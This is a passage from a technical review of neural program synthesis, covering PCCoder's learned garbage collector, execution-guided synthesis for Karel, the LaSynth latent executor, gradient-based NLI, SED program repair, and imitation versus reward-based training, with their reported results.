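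Fast search isn't enough, because the number of possible programs grows too quickly with length. DeepCoder's depth-first search tries about 3 million programs a second, partly because it reuses results when programs start with the same operations. But there are about 2 million programs of length three and 10 billion of length five. If that growth rate continued, trying every program of length eight would take more than 35 years.

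*Predictive Synthesis of API-Centric Code* (Nam, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared predicting a program's functions once with predicting them step by step, on 18 tasks in PyTorch, a library for manipulating arrays of numbers. In the paper's main example, the program has to stack two copies of a matrix and then swap two dimensions. A search without a model took 54.79 seconds, and a single DeepCoder-style prediction reduced this to 34.71 seconds. Predicting the next function from each intermediate value reduced it to 0.49 seconds.

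The average times are much closer, at 7.44 seconds for the single prediction and 5.87 seconds for repeated predictions. Repeated prediction missed one of the 18 tasks. Nam and colleagues trained their model on sequences of only one or two functions, so repeated prediction could improve little on a single prediction.

### PCCoder's network

Zohar and Wolf built PCCoder (Predict and Collect Coder) for DeepCoder's language. For each example, its network receives every variable in memory and the target output. A variable is an integer from -256 to 255 or a list of up to 20 such integers. The network replaces each integer with an embedding, a learned vector of 20 numbers, and fills unused positions with a null value. Two more numbers mark the type, so a variable becomes 20 × 20 + 2 = 402 numbers, which a small layer compresses to 56. With v memory slots, an example becomes 56(v + 1) numbers, including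 56 for the target.

Ten further layers process each example separately. Every layer receives the outputs of all the layers before it, and the last one produces a vector of 256 numbers. PCCoder averages these vectors over the examples. From the average, three output layers, or heads, make separate predictions:

- The statement head gives a probability to each complete next line, such as `Sort x2`.
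- The function head predicts the same line without its variables, such as `Sort`.
- The drop head gives each variable a probability that the rest of the program won't need it.

Shrivastava, Larochelle and Tarlow (2021), in *Learning to Combine Per-Example Solutions for Neural Program Synthesis*, give the sizes of the first two for a memory of 11 variables: 1,298 statements and 38 functions. `Map (*4)` and `Map (*3)` count as different functions here. Thirty of the 38 take one variable and eight take two, which gives

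30v + 8v² = 30 × 11 + 8 × 121 = 1,298

Many of these statements are invalid at any given step because they refer to an empty slot or apply a sort to a single number. Zohar and Wolf don't filter them out with type rules, so the network has to learn which ones are valid.

To make training data, they run random programs line by line. At each line they know the current values, the next statement and which variables the program still needs. The network minimizes the sum

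L = CE(S, Ŝ) + CE(F, F̂) + Σᵢ CE(Dᵢ, D̂ᵢ)

S and F are the predicted probabilities for the statement and the function, Dᵢ is the drop probability for variable i, and the hats mark the right answers. CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5 and 0.11 if it is 0.9. The search doesn't use the function head, which is useful only in training, where it gives the network an easier version of the main task.

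### One step with a full memory

Suppose PCCoder has only three memory slots and has run the first two operations of the program above on two examples. These examples and the probabilities below are invented.

| Memory | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x0 | [-5, 4, -3, -8] | [2, -6, -1] |
| x1 | [-5, -3, -8] | [-6, -1] |
| x2 | [-20, -12, -32] | [-24, -4] |
| Target | [-12, -20, -32] | [-4, -24] |

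In both examples, x2 already contains the right numbers in the wrong order. Reversing it would solve the second example but not the first. The statement head might give 0.6 to `Sort x2` and 0.2 to `Reverse x2`. The interpreter runs `Sort x2` on both examples and gets [-32, -20, -12] and [-24, -4].

The memory has no room for this result. If the drop head gives 0.7 to x0, 0.9 to x1 and 0.2 to x2, PCCoder removes x1 from both examples and puts the sorted list in its slot. The network then receives x0, the sorted list, x2 and the target, and can predict the reversal that completes the program. Removing x1 is safe here because no later line uses it.

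Zohar and Wolf call this a learned garbage collector, after the part of a programming language's runtime that frees unused memory. An ordinary garbage collector can check whether the program still refers to a value, but PCCoder has to predict whether a value will be needed, because the rest of the program hasn't been written yet.

### A search that widens until time runs out

PCCoder ranks partial programs by their probability and searches with complete anytime beam search (CAB; Zhang, 1998), which repeats a beam search with looser limits until it finds a solution or runs out of time. The first round keeps 100 partial programs and tries the ten most probable statements for each. Each later round doubles the number of programs kept and tries ten more statements for each.

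| Round | Partial programs kept | Statements tried for each | Candidates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 400 | 30 | 12,000 |

Easy tasks therefore finish quickly, while hard ones get a broader search. The "complete" in the name is mostly theoretical. Zhou and Hansen (2005) point out in *Beam-Stack Search* that such a method guarantees a solution only in a final round that discards nothing, when a step-by-step beam search may need memory that grows exponentially with depth. PCCoder would not try all 1,298 statements until round 130, when the beam would hold 100 × 2¹²⁹ programs. Widening the beam also doesn't recover a wrongly dropped variable, because every round drops the variable with the highest drop probability.

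PCCoder runs its network on every partial program in the beam at every step, whereas DeepCoder runs its network once per task. PCCoder therefore tries far fewer programs per second and relies on choosing better ones.

### Results against DeepCoder

Zohar and Wolf first trained PCCoder on programs of up to four statements and tested it on 100 tasks made from five-statement programs. It needed 259 seconds per task to solve 60% of them, compared with 2,654 for the original DeepCoder. PCCoder solved 95% with 2,793 seconds per task, while DeepCoder didn't reach 80% with 10,000. The DeepCoder times come from Balog and colleagues' paper, so the hardware differed, but DeepCoder had faster code.

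For a test on longer programs, Zohar and Wolf trained PCCoder on 143,000 programs of up to 12 statements. They reimplemented DeepCoder for comparison and tested each system on 500 tasks per program length, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per task.

| Statements in the original program | DeepCoder, reimplemented | PCCoder, 8 variables | PCCoder, 11 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
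| 8 | 11.2% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| 14 | 2.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |

The extra memory matters mainly for programs of length 14. With eight slots, the inputs and results fill the memory much sooner, so PCCoder must predict more often which values to remove.

These are the lengths of the programs that generated the examples, and PCCoder often found shorter solutions. Among its solutions to the 14-statement tasks with 11 variables, only 3% had 14 statements and 40% had eight or fewer. The solutions also had less in common with the original programs as length increased. Zohar and Wolf measured this similarity with CIDEr, a score for comparing sentences, treating each function as a word. The score fell from 72 at length five to 22 at length 14.

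Random programs can contain wasted steps even when they use every variable. One 12-statement program in the paper sorts a list, drops some elements from the front, keeps the positive numbers, reverses the list and sorts it again. The second sort only undoes the reversal, so both steps are wasted.

Performance also depends heavily on the time limit. Shrivastava and colleagues gave PCCoder five seconds, which they considered realistic for an interactive tool. After training on programs of up to 12 statements, it solved 70.9% of five-statement tasks and 14.7% of 14-statement tasks.

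N-PEPS improves on PCCoder by first searching for partial solutions, which are programs that fit a single example. In a test with four-statement tasks, these searches found programs that together covered all five examples in 82.4% of cases, while PCCoder found one program for all five in 77.0%. N-PEPS then uses attention to compare the current values with the values at each step of the partial solutions. When two states are similar, the line that came next in the partial solution becomes more likely in the new program. Over 30 sets of four-statement tasks, this raised the success rate from 77.8% to 87.1%. Adding up the lines of the partial solutions without comparing values reached only 82.7%. On 14-statement tasks the gain was smaller, from 14.7% to 17.4%.

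### Removing parts of the system

PCCoder differs from DeepCoder in its network, training and search as well as in its use of intermediate values. To separate these effects, Zohar and Wolf trained different versions on programs of up to eight statements. They tested each on 1,000 eight-statement tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full PCCoder | 83% |
| Without the drop head, removing variables at random | 77% |
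| With three ordinary layers instead of ten connected ones | 73% |
| Without the function head | 70% |
| With depth-first search instead of CAB | 67% |
| Without the function and drop heads | 66% |
| Without intermediate values | 4% |
| DeepCoder | 5% |
| RobustFill, Attention-B | 4% |

The drop head helps partly by choosing what to remove and partly by improving what the network learns. When Zohar and Wolf trained the drop head separately, so that it could not influence the main network, PCCoder solved 79% or 80% of problems, depending on the setup.

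The fall from 83% to 4% is by far the largest effect. A reviewer of Zohar and Wolf's paper proposed this comparison to isolate the contribution of the computed values. But the version without them also has no record of its earlier choices, so it receives the same input at every step and keeps making the same prediction, much as DeepCoder does.

RobustFill's network does receive the tokens already written, but it still solved only 4%. This suggests that the main advantage comes from seeing the values, though the RobustFill result comes from a reimplementation for a language other than its original one. The paper's official code repository, amitz25's *PCCoder*, lists several changes, including a different form of attention and a beam search that detects invalid statements early. The reimplementation also omits DP-Beam, because its check doesn't work on lists.

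### Five examples and a fixed memory

All these success rates measure only whether a program fits the given examples, and another of Zohar and Wolf's experiments suggests that some of the programs that fit are wrong. Using a network trained with ten examples per task, the search solved 84% of the tasks when it had to fit five examples but 78% when it had to fit all ten. The extra examples rule out accidental fits, though they may also make a correct program harder to find.

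The statement head needs a separate output for each possible line, which limits how far the method can scale. Because some lines take two variables, the number of outputs grows with the square of the memory size. A reviewer of the paper warned that this number could "easily blow up" in a richer language. DeepCoder's language avoids part of the problem by having no explicit branches or loops, so a program is a straight sequence of lines.

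Hernest (2019), in *Experiments with a PCCoder extension*, added a limited kind of branch. Two new functions, one for integers and one for lists, test an integer and return one of two values already in memory, so partial programs can still run. Each function takes three variables and one of five tests. With eight memory slots, this adds 2 × 5 × 8³ = 5,120 possible statements to the original 752. The training set, network and search time all roughly doubled, but accuracy did not fall much. After training on programs of up to five statements, the extended system solved at least 90% of six-statement tasks and about half of 14-statement tasks.

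## Branches, loops and partial programs that cannot be run

Hernest's branch picks one of two values the program has already computed, so an interpreter can run it immediately. An ordinary if-statement, however, contains code the synthesizer still has to write, and different examples may take different paths through it. A loop may run its body once on one example and ten times on another. Researchers have mostly studied these problems in Karel, a small language for moving a robot around a grid.

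### Karel

Karel is a teaching language that Stanford University uses in its introductory programming course. Its programs control a robot that stands on one cell of a grid of at most 18 × 18 cells and faces in one of four directions. The robot has five actions: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `pickMarker` and `putMarker`. Conditions test whether the way is clear ahead, to the left or to the right, and whether the robot's cell has markers. A program combines these with `if`, `ifelse`, `while` and `repeat`, which runs its body a fixed number of times. The language has no variables, so the grid is the whole execution state.

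*Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset that most later work uses. It has about 1.1 million random programs for training and 2,500 for testing, each with six pairs of grids. The synthesizer gets five pairs as examples, and its program counts as correct if it is right on all six. Generalization accuracy in Karel therefore uses only one held-out example per program, compared with six in RobustFill's tests.

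Their network resembles RobustFill's but reads grids instead of strings. It never receives the grids that the partial program would produce.

### Splitting the examples at an if-statement

*Execution-Guided Neural Program Synthesis* (Chen, Liu and Song, 2019) gives the same kind of network those missing grids. An input and an output are the first and last states of a run, so a network that can read both can also read an intermediate state in place of the input.

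For a plain sequence of actions, the method works much like PCCoder. The network predicts one statement, the interpreter runs it on every example, and the new grids replace the old ones as the network's input. This continues until the network predicts an end marker. PCCoder has to choose which old values to keep, but a Karel program can't read an earlier grid, so the current one is enough.

An if-statement takes five steps:

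1. The network predicts the condition from all the examples.
2. The interpreter tests the condition on each example and divides the examples into two groups.
3. The network writes the true branch using only the examples for which the condition holds. The interpreter runs each new statement on them, until the network predicts `else`.
4. The network writes the false branch in the same way from the other examples, until it predicts `fi`, which closes the if-statement.
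5. The two groups rejoin, each example with the grid that its own branch produced.

Suppose the robot starts on the first cell of a corridor, facing along it, and the program to find is this one:

```
ifelse(markersPresent): pickMarker
else: putMarker
move
```

The table follows three invented examples. Each entry gives the number of markers on the first cell and the robot's position.

| Stage | Example A | Example B | Example C |
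|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 marker, cell 1 | 0 markers, cell 1 | 3 markers, cell 1 |
| True branch: `pickMarker` | 0 markers, cell 1 | | 2 markers, cell 1 |
| False branch: `putMarker` | | 1 marker, cell 1 | |
| Rejoined: `move` | 0 markers, cell 2 | 1 marker, cell 2 | 2 markers, cell 2 |

The last row matches the desired outputs. At the start the examples seem to conflict, because the first cell has to lose a marker in A and C and gain one in B, and no single action does both. After the split, all the examples within a group need the same change to the markers. When the groups rejoin, all three grids have the right markers and the robot is one cell short of its final position, so the network can predict `move` for all of them.

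Inside a branch, the target is still the final output. After `pickMarker`, examples A and C still differ from their targets because the robot hasn't moved yet. The network could put `move` in both the true and false branches, which would make the program longer without changing its behavior. The network has to learn from its training data when to close a branch and leave the remaining work to later statements.

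The method treats a loop as a repeated branch, since "while C, do B" means the same as "if C, do B and then start the loop again". The network predicts the condition and writes the body from the examples for which the condition holds, as it would for a true branch. It doesn't have to write a second round, because later rounds reuse the same condition and body.

### Cutting programs into training samples

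The Karel dataset contains complete programs, but the network has to predict one piece at a time from any intermediate grid. Chen, Liu and Song run each training program on its examples and split it into training samples as it runs. The small program above yields seven samples.

| Current grids | Piece to predict |
|---|---|
| A, B and C at the start | `if markersPresent then` |
| A and C at the start | `pickMarker` |
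| A and C after `pickMarker` | `else` |
| B at the start | `putMarker` |
| B after `putMarker` | `fi` |
| A, B and C after the branches | `move` |
| A, B and C at their targets | end marker |

Each sample pairs the current grids with the final outputs. Samples from inside a branch contain fewer examples, but the network, like RobustFill's, accepts any number of examples. The procedure needs only an interpreter, not new labels.

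### Results on Karel

The supervised networks in this table learned to reproduce the reference programs. Reinforcement learning instead rewards any program that gives the right outputs. Exact match is the share of tasks for which the synthesizer returns the reference program.

| System | Generalization | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 71.91% | 39.94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.12% | 32.17% |
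| Execution guidance, supervised | 85.08% | 40.88% |
| Execution guidance and reinforcement learning | 86.04% | 39.40% |
| The same, 15 models combined | 92.00% | 45.64% |

The first two rows come from Bunel and colleagues and the rest from Chen, Liu and Song. Execution guidance adds 13 percentage points to supervised training, and reinforcement learning then adds only one more point, or 24 of the 2,500 test tasks.

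The combined system uses 15 copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights. The copies have similar accuracy but solve somewhat different tasks. The system runs all of their programs, discards any that fail one of the five examples, and returns the program that the most copies proposed. Returning the shortest program instead gives 91.68%, and works better when there are only a few models. Combining models also helps without execution guidance. Together, 15 networks trained with reinforcement learning reach 84.84%, about the same as one execution-guided network.

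The table probably overstates the benefit of the intermediate grids. Bunel and colleagues scored their network's most probable program without checking it on the five examples. Chen, Liu and Song used a beam of 64 and chose the most probable of the "remaining programs", which suggests they had already removed those that failed the examples. Such a check can matter a great deal, because at least one of the 50 most probable programs from Bunel and colleagues' supervised network was right on all six examples in 86.37% of tasks.

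### Why exact match hardly rises

Execution guidance raises generalization from 71.91% to 85.08% but exact match only from 39.94% to 40.88%. One reason is that several programs can behave alike on the given examples, which Bunel and colleagues call program aliasing. They illustrate it with a robot that walks around a small square and leaves a marker on each corner:

```
repeat(4): putMarker, move, turnLeft
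while(noMarkersPresent): putMarker, move, turnLeft
```

The second program also stops after four rounds, because the robot has returned to the first marker. Exact match accepts only the version in the dataset. But the two programs aren't equivalent on every grid. If a later corner already has a marker, the `while` loop stops there and the `repeat` loop continues.

Chen, Liu and Song add two explanations. Their network learns from short pieces rather than whole programs, so it has less opportunity to learn the patterns of the random generator that produced the dataset. It also tends to find short programs, while the reference program is often longer than necessary. If the robot has to advance one cell, the network will usually predict a single `move`, even where the randomly generated program takes a more complicated route.

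They argue that generalization is the more useful measure, since exact match mainly tests how well a synthesizer imitates the program generator. That is reasonable for a user who only needs the right outputs. But a single held-out grid may not distinguish two programs like the ones above, so some programs counted as correct would fail on further grids.

### Branches without examples and loops that run once

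Splitting the examples between branches leaves less evidence for each branch. If only one of a task's five examples enters a branch, and the robot in that example moves one cell and ends up against a wall, both `move` and `while(frontIsClear): move` fit. The other four examples do not help to choose between them.

A branch may also have no examples. Bunel and colleagues chose the six pairs of grids so that every conditional in the program is reached by at least one of them. But the synthesizer receives only five pairs, and the sixth may be the only one that reaches a particular conditional. Even when the examples reach a conditional, they may not cover both of its branches. Chen, Song and Tian (2021), in *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis*, found random Karel programs with conditions that are true on all six inputs, or false on all six.

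Chen, Liu and Song's published algorithm has no special rule for an empty group. When a group is empty, the network must write the branch without any grids to work from, and whatever it writes will pass the check because no example runs that code. If the held-out grid enters the branch, the result depends on a guess.

Loops have a different problem, because the interpreter in the printed algorithm runs the loop's body only once and passes the resulting grids to the rest of the program. Suppose the robot is at the start of a corridor of ten cells and the network writes `while(frontIsClear): move`. The finished loop would take the robot to cell 10, but the network predicts what comes next from a grid with the robot on cell 2, as if the rest of the program had to move it the other eight cells.

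*Synthesize, Execute and Debug* (Gupta, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), co-written by two of the method's inventors, Chen and Song, raises this objection. It points out that running the body once makes a while-loop equivalent to an if-statement, so the grids aren't always informative. An interpreter could run the whole loop after its body is complete, but while the network is still writing the body, there is no way to know what the later rounds will do.

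### Programs with holes

Execution guidance needs partial programs that can run, and many languages don't provide them. To run partial string programs, Ellis and colleagues had to redesign RobustFill's language, splitting operations that take several arguments into smaller steps. Nye, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Representing Partial Programs with Blended Abstract Semantics*, leave the language unchanged and use neural networks in place of the parts that can't run yet.

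One of their examples is a language for building towers of blocks. The program

```
loop(4, [buildColumn(1), moveHand(?)])
```

can't run until a number fills the hole, but it already has a flaw if the target picture contains columns two blocks high. This program builds only columns of height one. Concord, described earlier, detects such dead ends with rules about each operation. Nye and colleagues train a network to recognize them.

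The method runs every part of an unfinished program that it can. For the expression `(2 * x) + ?` with x = 3, where `?` is a hole still to be filled, the interpreter computes 2 × 3 = 6. A small network produces a vector for the hole from the values available there, and another network converts the 6 into a vector. A third network, which stands in for addition, combines the two into a vector that represents what the unfinished expression might produce. The synthesizer compares this vector with the desired output to choose the next piece.

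Nye and colleagues tested this on towers, strings, and lists, with a richer set of list functions than DeepCoder's language has. On lists, the method solved 5% to 10% more tasks than a network that read the program's text, for the same amount of search. On strings, it did better than a version of RobustFill trained on the same language, but worse than a system that could run every step in the redesigned language. Learning to approximate execution is therefore useful, but real execution is better where it is available. The method also needs a separate network for every operation, which becomes a burden in a large language.

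### LaSynth: approximating execution for C

The problem is worse in a general-purpose language such as C. A C program cannot run until a compiler translates it, and compilers reject code that breaks off in the middle of a loop. Even when a line is complete, it may be impossible to compute its effect until the surrounding code is finished.

LaSynth, the system that Chen, Song and Tian built for such programs, replaces the interpreter with a neural network called the latent executor. As the program writer produces each token, the executor updates an estimate of the values that the rest of the program will receive:

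Î₀ = I

Îₜ = Executor(Îₜ₋₁, hₜ)

I is the real input, Îₜ is the estimate after token t, and hₜ is the program writer's hidden state. The program writer is similar to RobustFill's and attends to both the input and the output. But when it chooses the next token, it uses the latest estimate in place of the original input.

The programs in these experiments transform lists of integers between -4 and 4. For each position, the executor assigns a probability to each of the nine possible values, and LaSynth averages the values' embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. If the executor assigns probability 0.7 to the value 3 and 0.3 to the value 2, the program writer receives 0.7 times the embedding of 3 plus 0.3 times the embedding of 2. This average can represent uncertainty about the result, unlike the single value an interpreter would return.

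Nobody can provide the right intermediate values for unfinished C, so LaSynth trains the executor only on where it ends up:

loss = Σₜ loss(pₜ, pₜ*) + loss(Î_T, O)

The first term compares each predicted token pₜ with the token pₜ* in the reference program. The second compares the estimate after the last token, Î_T, with the desired output O. The earlier estimates only have to help the program writer and lead to the right final result, so they can differ from the values that a real run would produce.

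One of the programs that LaSynth found, and that versions without the executor got wrong, shows why this can help. With numbers in place of its variables, it comes down to two steps:

```
a[0] = 1
a[4] = a[4] - 1
```

The program sets the first element of the list to 1 and subtracts 1 from the fifth, so the input [3, 0, 2, -1, 4] becomes [1, 0, 2, -1, 3]. After the first step, a good estimate of the list is [1, 0, 2, -1, 4], which differs from the output in only one place. A network that always reads the original input still receives a list that differs in two places, and must infer from the tokens it has already generated which difference they account for.

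Chen, Song and Tian trained the system on 500,000 random programs of up to 256 tokens. The programs could contain if-statements, for-loops, addition and subtraction, but no library calls. Each task had five examples and five held-out tests, and a program had to pass all ten.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full LaSynth | 55.2% |
| Without the table of possible additions and subtractions | 53.7% |
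| Executor trained, but estimates not given to the program writer | 42.9% |
| Without the executor | 38.6% |
| RobustFill | 37.6% |

The table of sums in the second row is an extra component that contributes little. It suggests, for instance, adding 2 when the input is 2 and the output is 4. The executor accounts for nearly all of LaSynth's lead over RobustFill. Training the executor without passing on its estimates gains 4.3 points, and using those estimates while writing the program gains another 12.3. A larger RobustFill network did no better than the original, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

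LaSynth still fails on almost half of these small tasks. Its design also depends on the narrow range of values, because the executor has one output for each possible integer and the table lists every sum that stays between -4 and 4. Programs with larger numbers would need a different representation.

In Karel, a language with simple actions, the learned executor can be compared with a real interpreter. LaSynth, which uses the learned executor, reaches 83.68%, surprisingly close to the 85.08% reached by the supervised version of execution guidance, which uses the interpreter.

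Like the Karel systems, LaSynth often finds a simpler program than the reference. One C task only requires changing the third element to 3. The randomly generated reference program also copies the fifth element onto itself, which has no effect, and LaSynth omits that step. To improve the training data, Chen, Song and Tian replaced the random programs with the model's own wherever these passed all the tests, then trained the model again. After two rounds, accuracy on C rose from 55.2% to 56.5%. With only a tenth of the training data, it rose from 11.9% to 41.7%.

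They report a similar gain on Karel, from 86.04% to 89.36%. The execution-guided model with reinforcement learning scored 86.04%, while LaSynth scored 83.68%, so the gain is probably an improvement on the execution-guided model. After the first round, nearly half of the Karel training programs had no branches or loops. Much of the control flow in the random dataset was therefore not needed to satisfy its examples, which also helps explain the low exact-match scores.

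### Execution that a network learns by itself

LaSynth tracks values with a separate component, but an ordinary language model may learn to do some of this without one. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a Transformer language model to write Karel programs from five pairs of input and output grids. The training text contained inputs, outputs and programs, but no intermediate grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs fitted their examples.

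Jin and Rinard then trained small networks, called probes, to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's internal state. The best probe reached an average accuracy of 82.3%. This information became easier to read during the stage of training when the model's programs became correct.

If the model's internal state stored only the program's text, a probe might learn to run the program itself. To test for this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes to read what the robot's state would be if the actions had different meanings. If the model stored only text, the new probes should have done about as well as the old ones, but they did worse. The model's internal state apparently contains some information about the program's real effects.

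This weakens the case that a synthesizer needs an interpreter or a special executor to take account of intermediate states. But the programs were sequences of at most ten actions, with no branches or loops. The probes also recovered only three features of the grid, with errors, whereas an interpreter gives the network the complete grid every time.

### Learning the operations and their interpreter

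LaSynth approximates the behavior of an existing language. The Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), introduced in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026), instead learns its own language. It learns both a set of operations and a network that runs them, using only inputs and outputs.

One network reads the examples and writes a program as a sequence of tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of 512 tokens that have no meaning before training. A second network, the interpreter, starts with the input and applies the tokens one at a time. Each token turns the current state into a new one, so every partial program can run.

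During training, NLI infers a program from all but one of a task's examples and predicts the output of the remaining one. It represents each token as a probability distribution over the vocabulary, so small changes to the program produce small changes in the result and ordinary gradient-based training works. As training proceeds, the distributions sharpen until nearly all the probability at each position is on one token. A small penalty on the number of different tokens encourages NLI to reuse them.

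The same property lets NLI search in an unusual way on a new task. It runs its initial program on the examples, measures the error in the outputs, and adjusts the program's token probabilities to reduce that error. In most of the experiments, Macfarlane and colleagues repeated this for 100 steps from 1,024 starting points.

In one experiment, NLI learned to shift a sequence to the left by one to five places. It developed one token for a shift of one and another for a shift of two. For a shift of eight, which never occurred in training, the search combined four shift-by-one tokens with two shift-by-two tokens. The table gives accuracy on this test and two others.

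| Training tasks | Test tasks | NLI without search | NLI with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts of 1 to 5 | Shifts of 6 to 10 | 0% | 99% |
| Shifts of 7 to 9 | Shifts of 1 to 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Single operations | Combinations of operations | 17% | 91% |

The learned operations aren't enough without search, because the first guess nearly always fails on new combinations. Search alone isn't enough either, since an earlier system that uses the same kind of search but represents a whole program as one continuous vector solved 3%, 0% and 29% of the test tasks. On DeepCoder's list language, NLI was competitive with ExeDec, even though ExeDec learns from reference programs.

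NLI avoids the problem of unfinished code by leaving out the features that cause it. Its programs have no conditional branches, and its operations take no arguments, so it can't have a single "add k" operation that works for every k. LaSynth makes errors, but it produces C code that a person can read and a compiler can run exactly. An NLI program runs only on the network that learned its language, and that network can make mistakes on a new input even when the sequence of operations is right.

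### Repairing a complete program

A synthesizer can also finish a program, run it, and then correct it. SED (Synthesize, Execute and Debug), by Gupta and colleagues, works this way, and language models that revise their code after a failed test follow the same basic procedure. This approach doesn't require defining how unfinished code should run, and it lets loops run for their full number of iterations instead of once.

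SED starts with the candidates from an ordinary synthesizer and runs each on the five examples. If none passes all five, SED gives the one that passes the most to a second network, the debugger. The debugger goes through the program token by token, and at each step it keeps the token, deletes it, replaces it or inserts another one. SED runs the edited programs and again picks the most promising. It also keeps the earlier versions so that it can return to one if an edit doesn't help.

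One version of the debugger also takes the grids from the full run as input. It pairs each token with the average of the vectors for the grids the token produced. For a token that starts a loop, the average covers every iteration.

The debugger has to be trained on wrong programs, and a good synthesizer makes too few mistakes to provide enough of them. Gupta and colleagues therefore made one to three random changes to each correct program and trained the debugger to undo them. They then trained it further on the synthesizer's real mistakes. The table gives generalization accuracy on Karel with the best version of the debugger for each synthesizer.

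| Synthesizer | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Without execution guidance, one candidate | 61.00% | 83.88% |
| Without execution guidance, beam of 32 | 78.00% | 85.72% |
| With execution guidance, beam of 64 | 87.36% | 89.80% |
| 15 execution-guided models combined | 91.68% | 92.22% |

Repair helps most when the first attempt is weak. It still improves the execution-guided synthesizer, so it fixes some errors that execution guidance misses. For the combined models, the gain is half a percentage point, or about 13 tasks.

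Some of the improvement comes from trying more programs. SED reached 85.40% with the synthesizer that has no execution guidance, examining an average of 687 programs per task. Plain beam search with the same synthesizer and the same number of programs reached 84.08%, up from 78.00% with a beam of 32. Editing therefore added 1.3 points more than the wider search alone. The wider search also came within about a point of the 85.08% that Chen, Liu and Song report for a single execution-guided model, although it tried about ten times as many programs.

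Reading the intermediate grids made little difference to the final debugger. After training on the synthesizer's real mistakes, it reached 85.72% with the grids and 85.68% without them. With the execution-guided synthesizer, it did slightly better without the grids.

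## Training a model to choose operations

The systems described so far mostly learn from randomly generated tasks, each paired with a program that solves it. The simplest way to train a policy is to teach it to copy those programs.

### Imitating sampled programs

PCCoder and the execution-guided Karel system learn from recorded runs of sampled programs, which pair each state with the next operation. The program that squares each number in [5, 3, -4] and then sorts the result yields two training pairs. Given [5, 3, -4] and the target [9, 16, 25], the model should predict squaring. Once [25, 9, 16] is also available, it should predict sorting.

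Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the following sum over all the sampled programs:

Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ, spec)

Here sₜ is the state before step t, and aₜ is the operation that the sampled program used at that step. RobustFill's training maximizes the same kind of sum, but over tokens.

This is a form of imitation learning, in which a model copies an expert's choices. The model gets feedback on every step, and the computer can generate as many programs as the researchers want.

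### Mistakes lead to unfamiliar states

During imitation, every state comes from a partial program that is on its way to the target, but at test time the states come from the model's own choices. If it sorts [5, 3, -4] first, its next prediction starts from a state that the sampled program never reached, and a mistake there leads to a state even less like the training states.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how errors can compound when a model learns to imitate an expert. Suppose the model errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. If one error can make it err at every later step, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε. With an error rate of 5% and ten steps, Tε is 0.5 mistakes and the upper limit, T²ε, is 5.

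A simpler estimate assumes that the model is right with the same probability p at every step, that the steps are independent, and that any error is fatal. The chance of completing t steps is then pᵗ. With 95% accuracy per step, ten steps succeed with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to show how much small improvements in per-step accuracy matter. The chance of success falls below one half at 14 steps when accuracy is 95%, but not until 69 steps when it is 99%.

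Sinha and colleagues' experiments with language models also show where the formula overestimates performance. The models had to keep a running sum of numbers that they looked up in a given dictionary, so they didn't need to plan. When the researchers put more wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the models became less accurate on later turns. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. Unlike the models that made these errors, a program synthesizer with an interpreter can't get the running values wrong, but it can still choose an operation that leads to an unfamiliar state.

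The 60% figure can also be too low, because a step that differs from the sampled program isn't always an error. For example, `ZipWith (*) x0 x0` and `Map (**2) x0` both square a list. If half of the model's 5% of "errors" are harmless alternatives, the real accuracy per step is 97.5%, and ten steps succeed about 78% of the time. Later steps can also repair some real mistakes, such as sorting too early, if the limit allows an extra operation. Beam search helps too, since the right operation only has to stay in the beam, not rank first.

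Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), trains the model on states that its own actions lead to. The current model runs, the expert gives the right action for each state it reaches, and these pairs are added to the training data for the next model. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, the extra loss from the model's mistakes grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

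A sampled program specifies the right operations only along its own path. In DeepCoder's list language, this is often enough. The original list is still available after an unnecessary sort, so the next line of the sampled program is still a good choice. In Karel, a wrong action changes the only grid, so the right next action has to come from a new program that starts from the changed grid. CrossBeam, a later system, trains on states from its own searches.

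### Rewarding any program that works

Imitation also penalizes harmless alternatives during training, a problem caused by program aliasing. Suppose the sampled program uses `Map (**2)` and the model splits its probability equally between that and the equivalent `ZipWith`. Either choice would be right, but the penalty is the same as if the model had given half its probability to a useless operation.

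Aliasing can also make a wrong program the most probable one, even when most of the probability is on programs that work. For example, a model might assign 12% to each of five working programs, for a total of 60%, and 20% to a single program that doesn't work.

Bunel and colleagues replaced the imitation objective with the expected reward:

Σ_λ p(λ | examples) R(λ)

The sum runs over all programs λ, and p is the probability that the network gives to each. R(λ) is 1 if the program is right on all six pairs of grids, including the one the network doesn't receive, and 0 otherwise. Moving probability from programs that fail to any program that works therefore increases the sum. The network also trains on programs it wrote itself, which reduces the mismatch between training and use.

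Computing this sum over every Karel program is infeasible. The standard method, REINFORCE, samples programs from the network and makes the successful ones more probable. But a trained network tends to produce the same few programs repeatedly. Bunel and colleagues instead took the most probable programs from a beam search, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and computed the expected reward over this small set.

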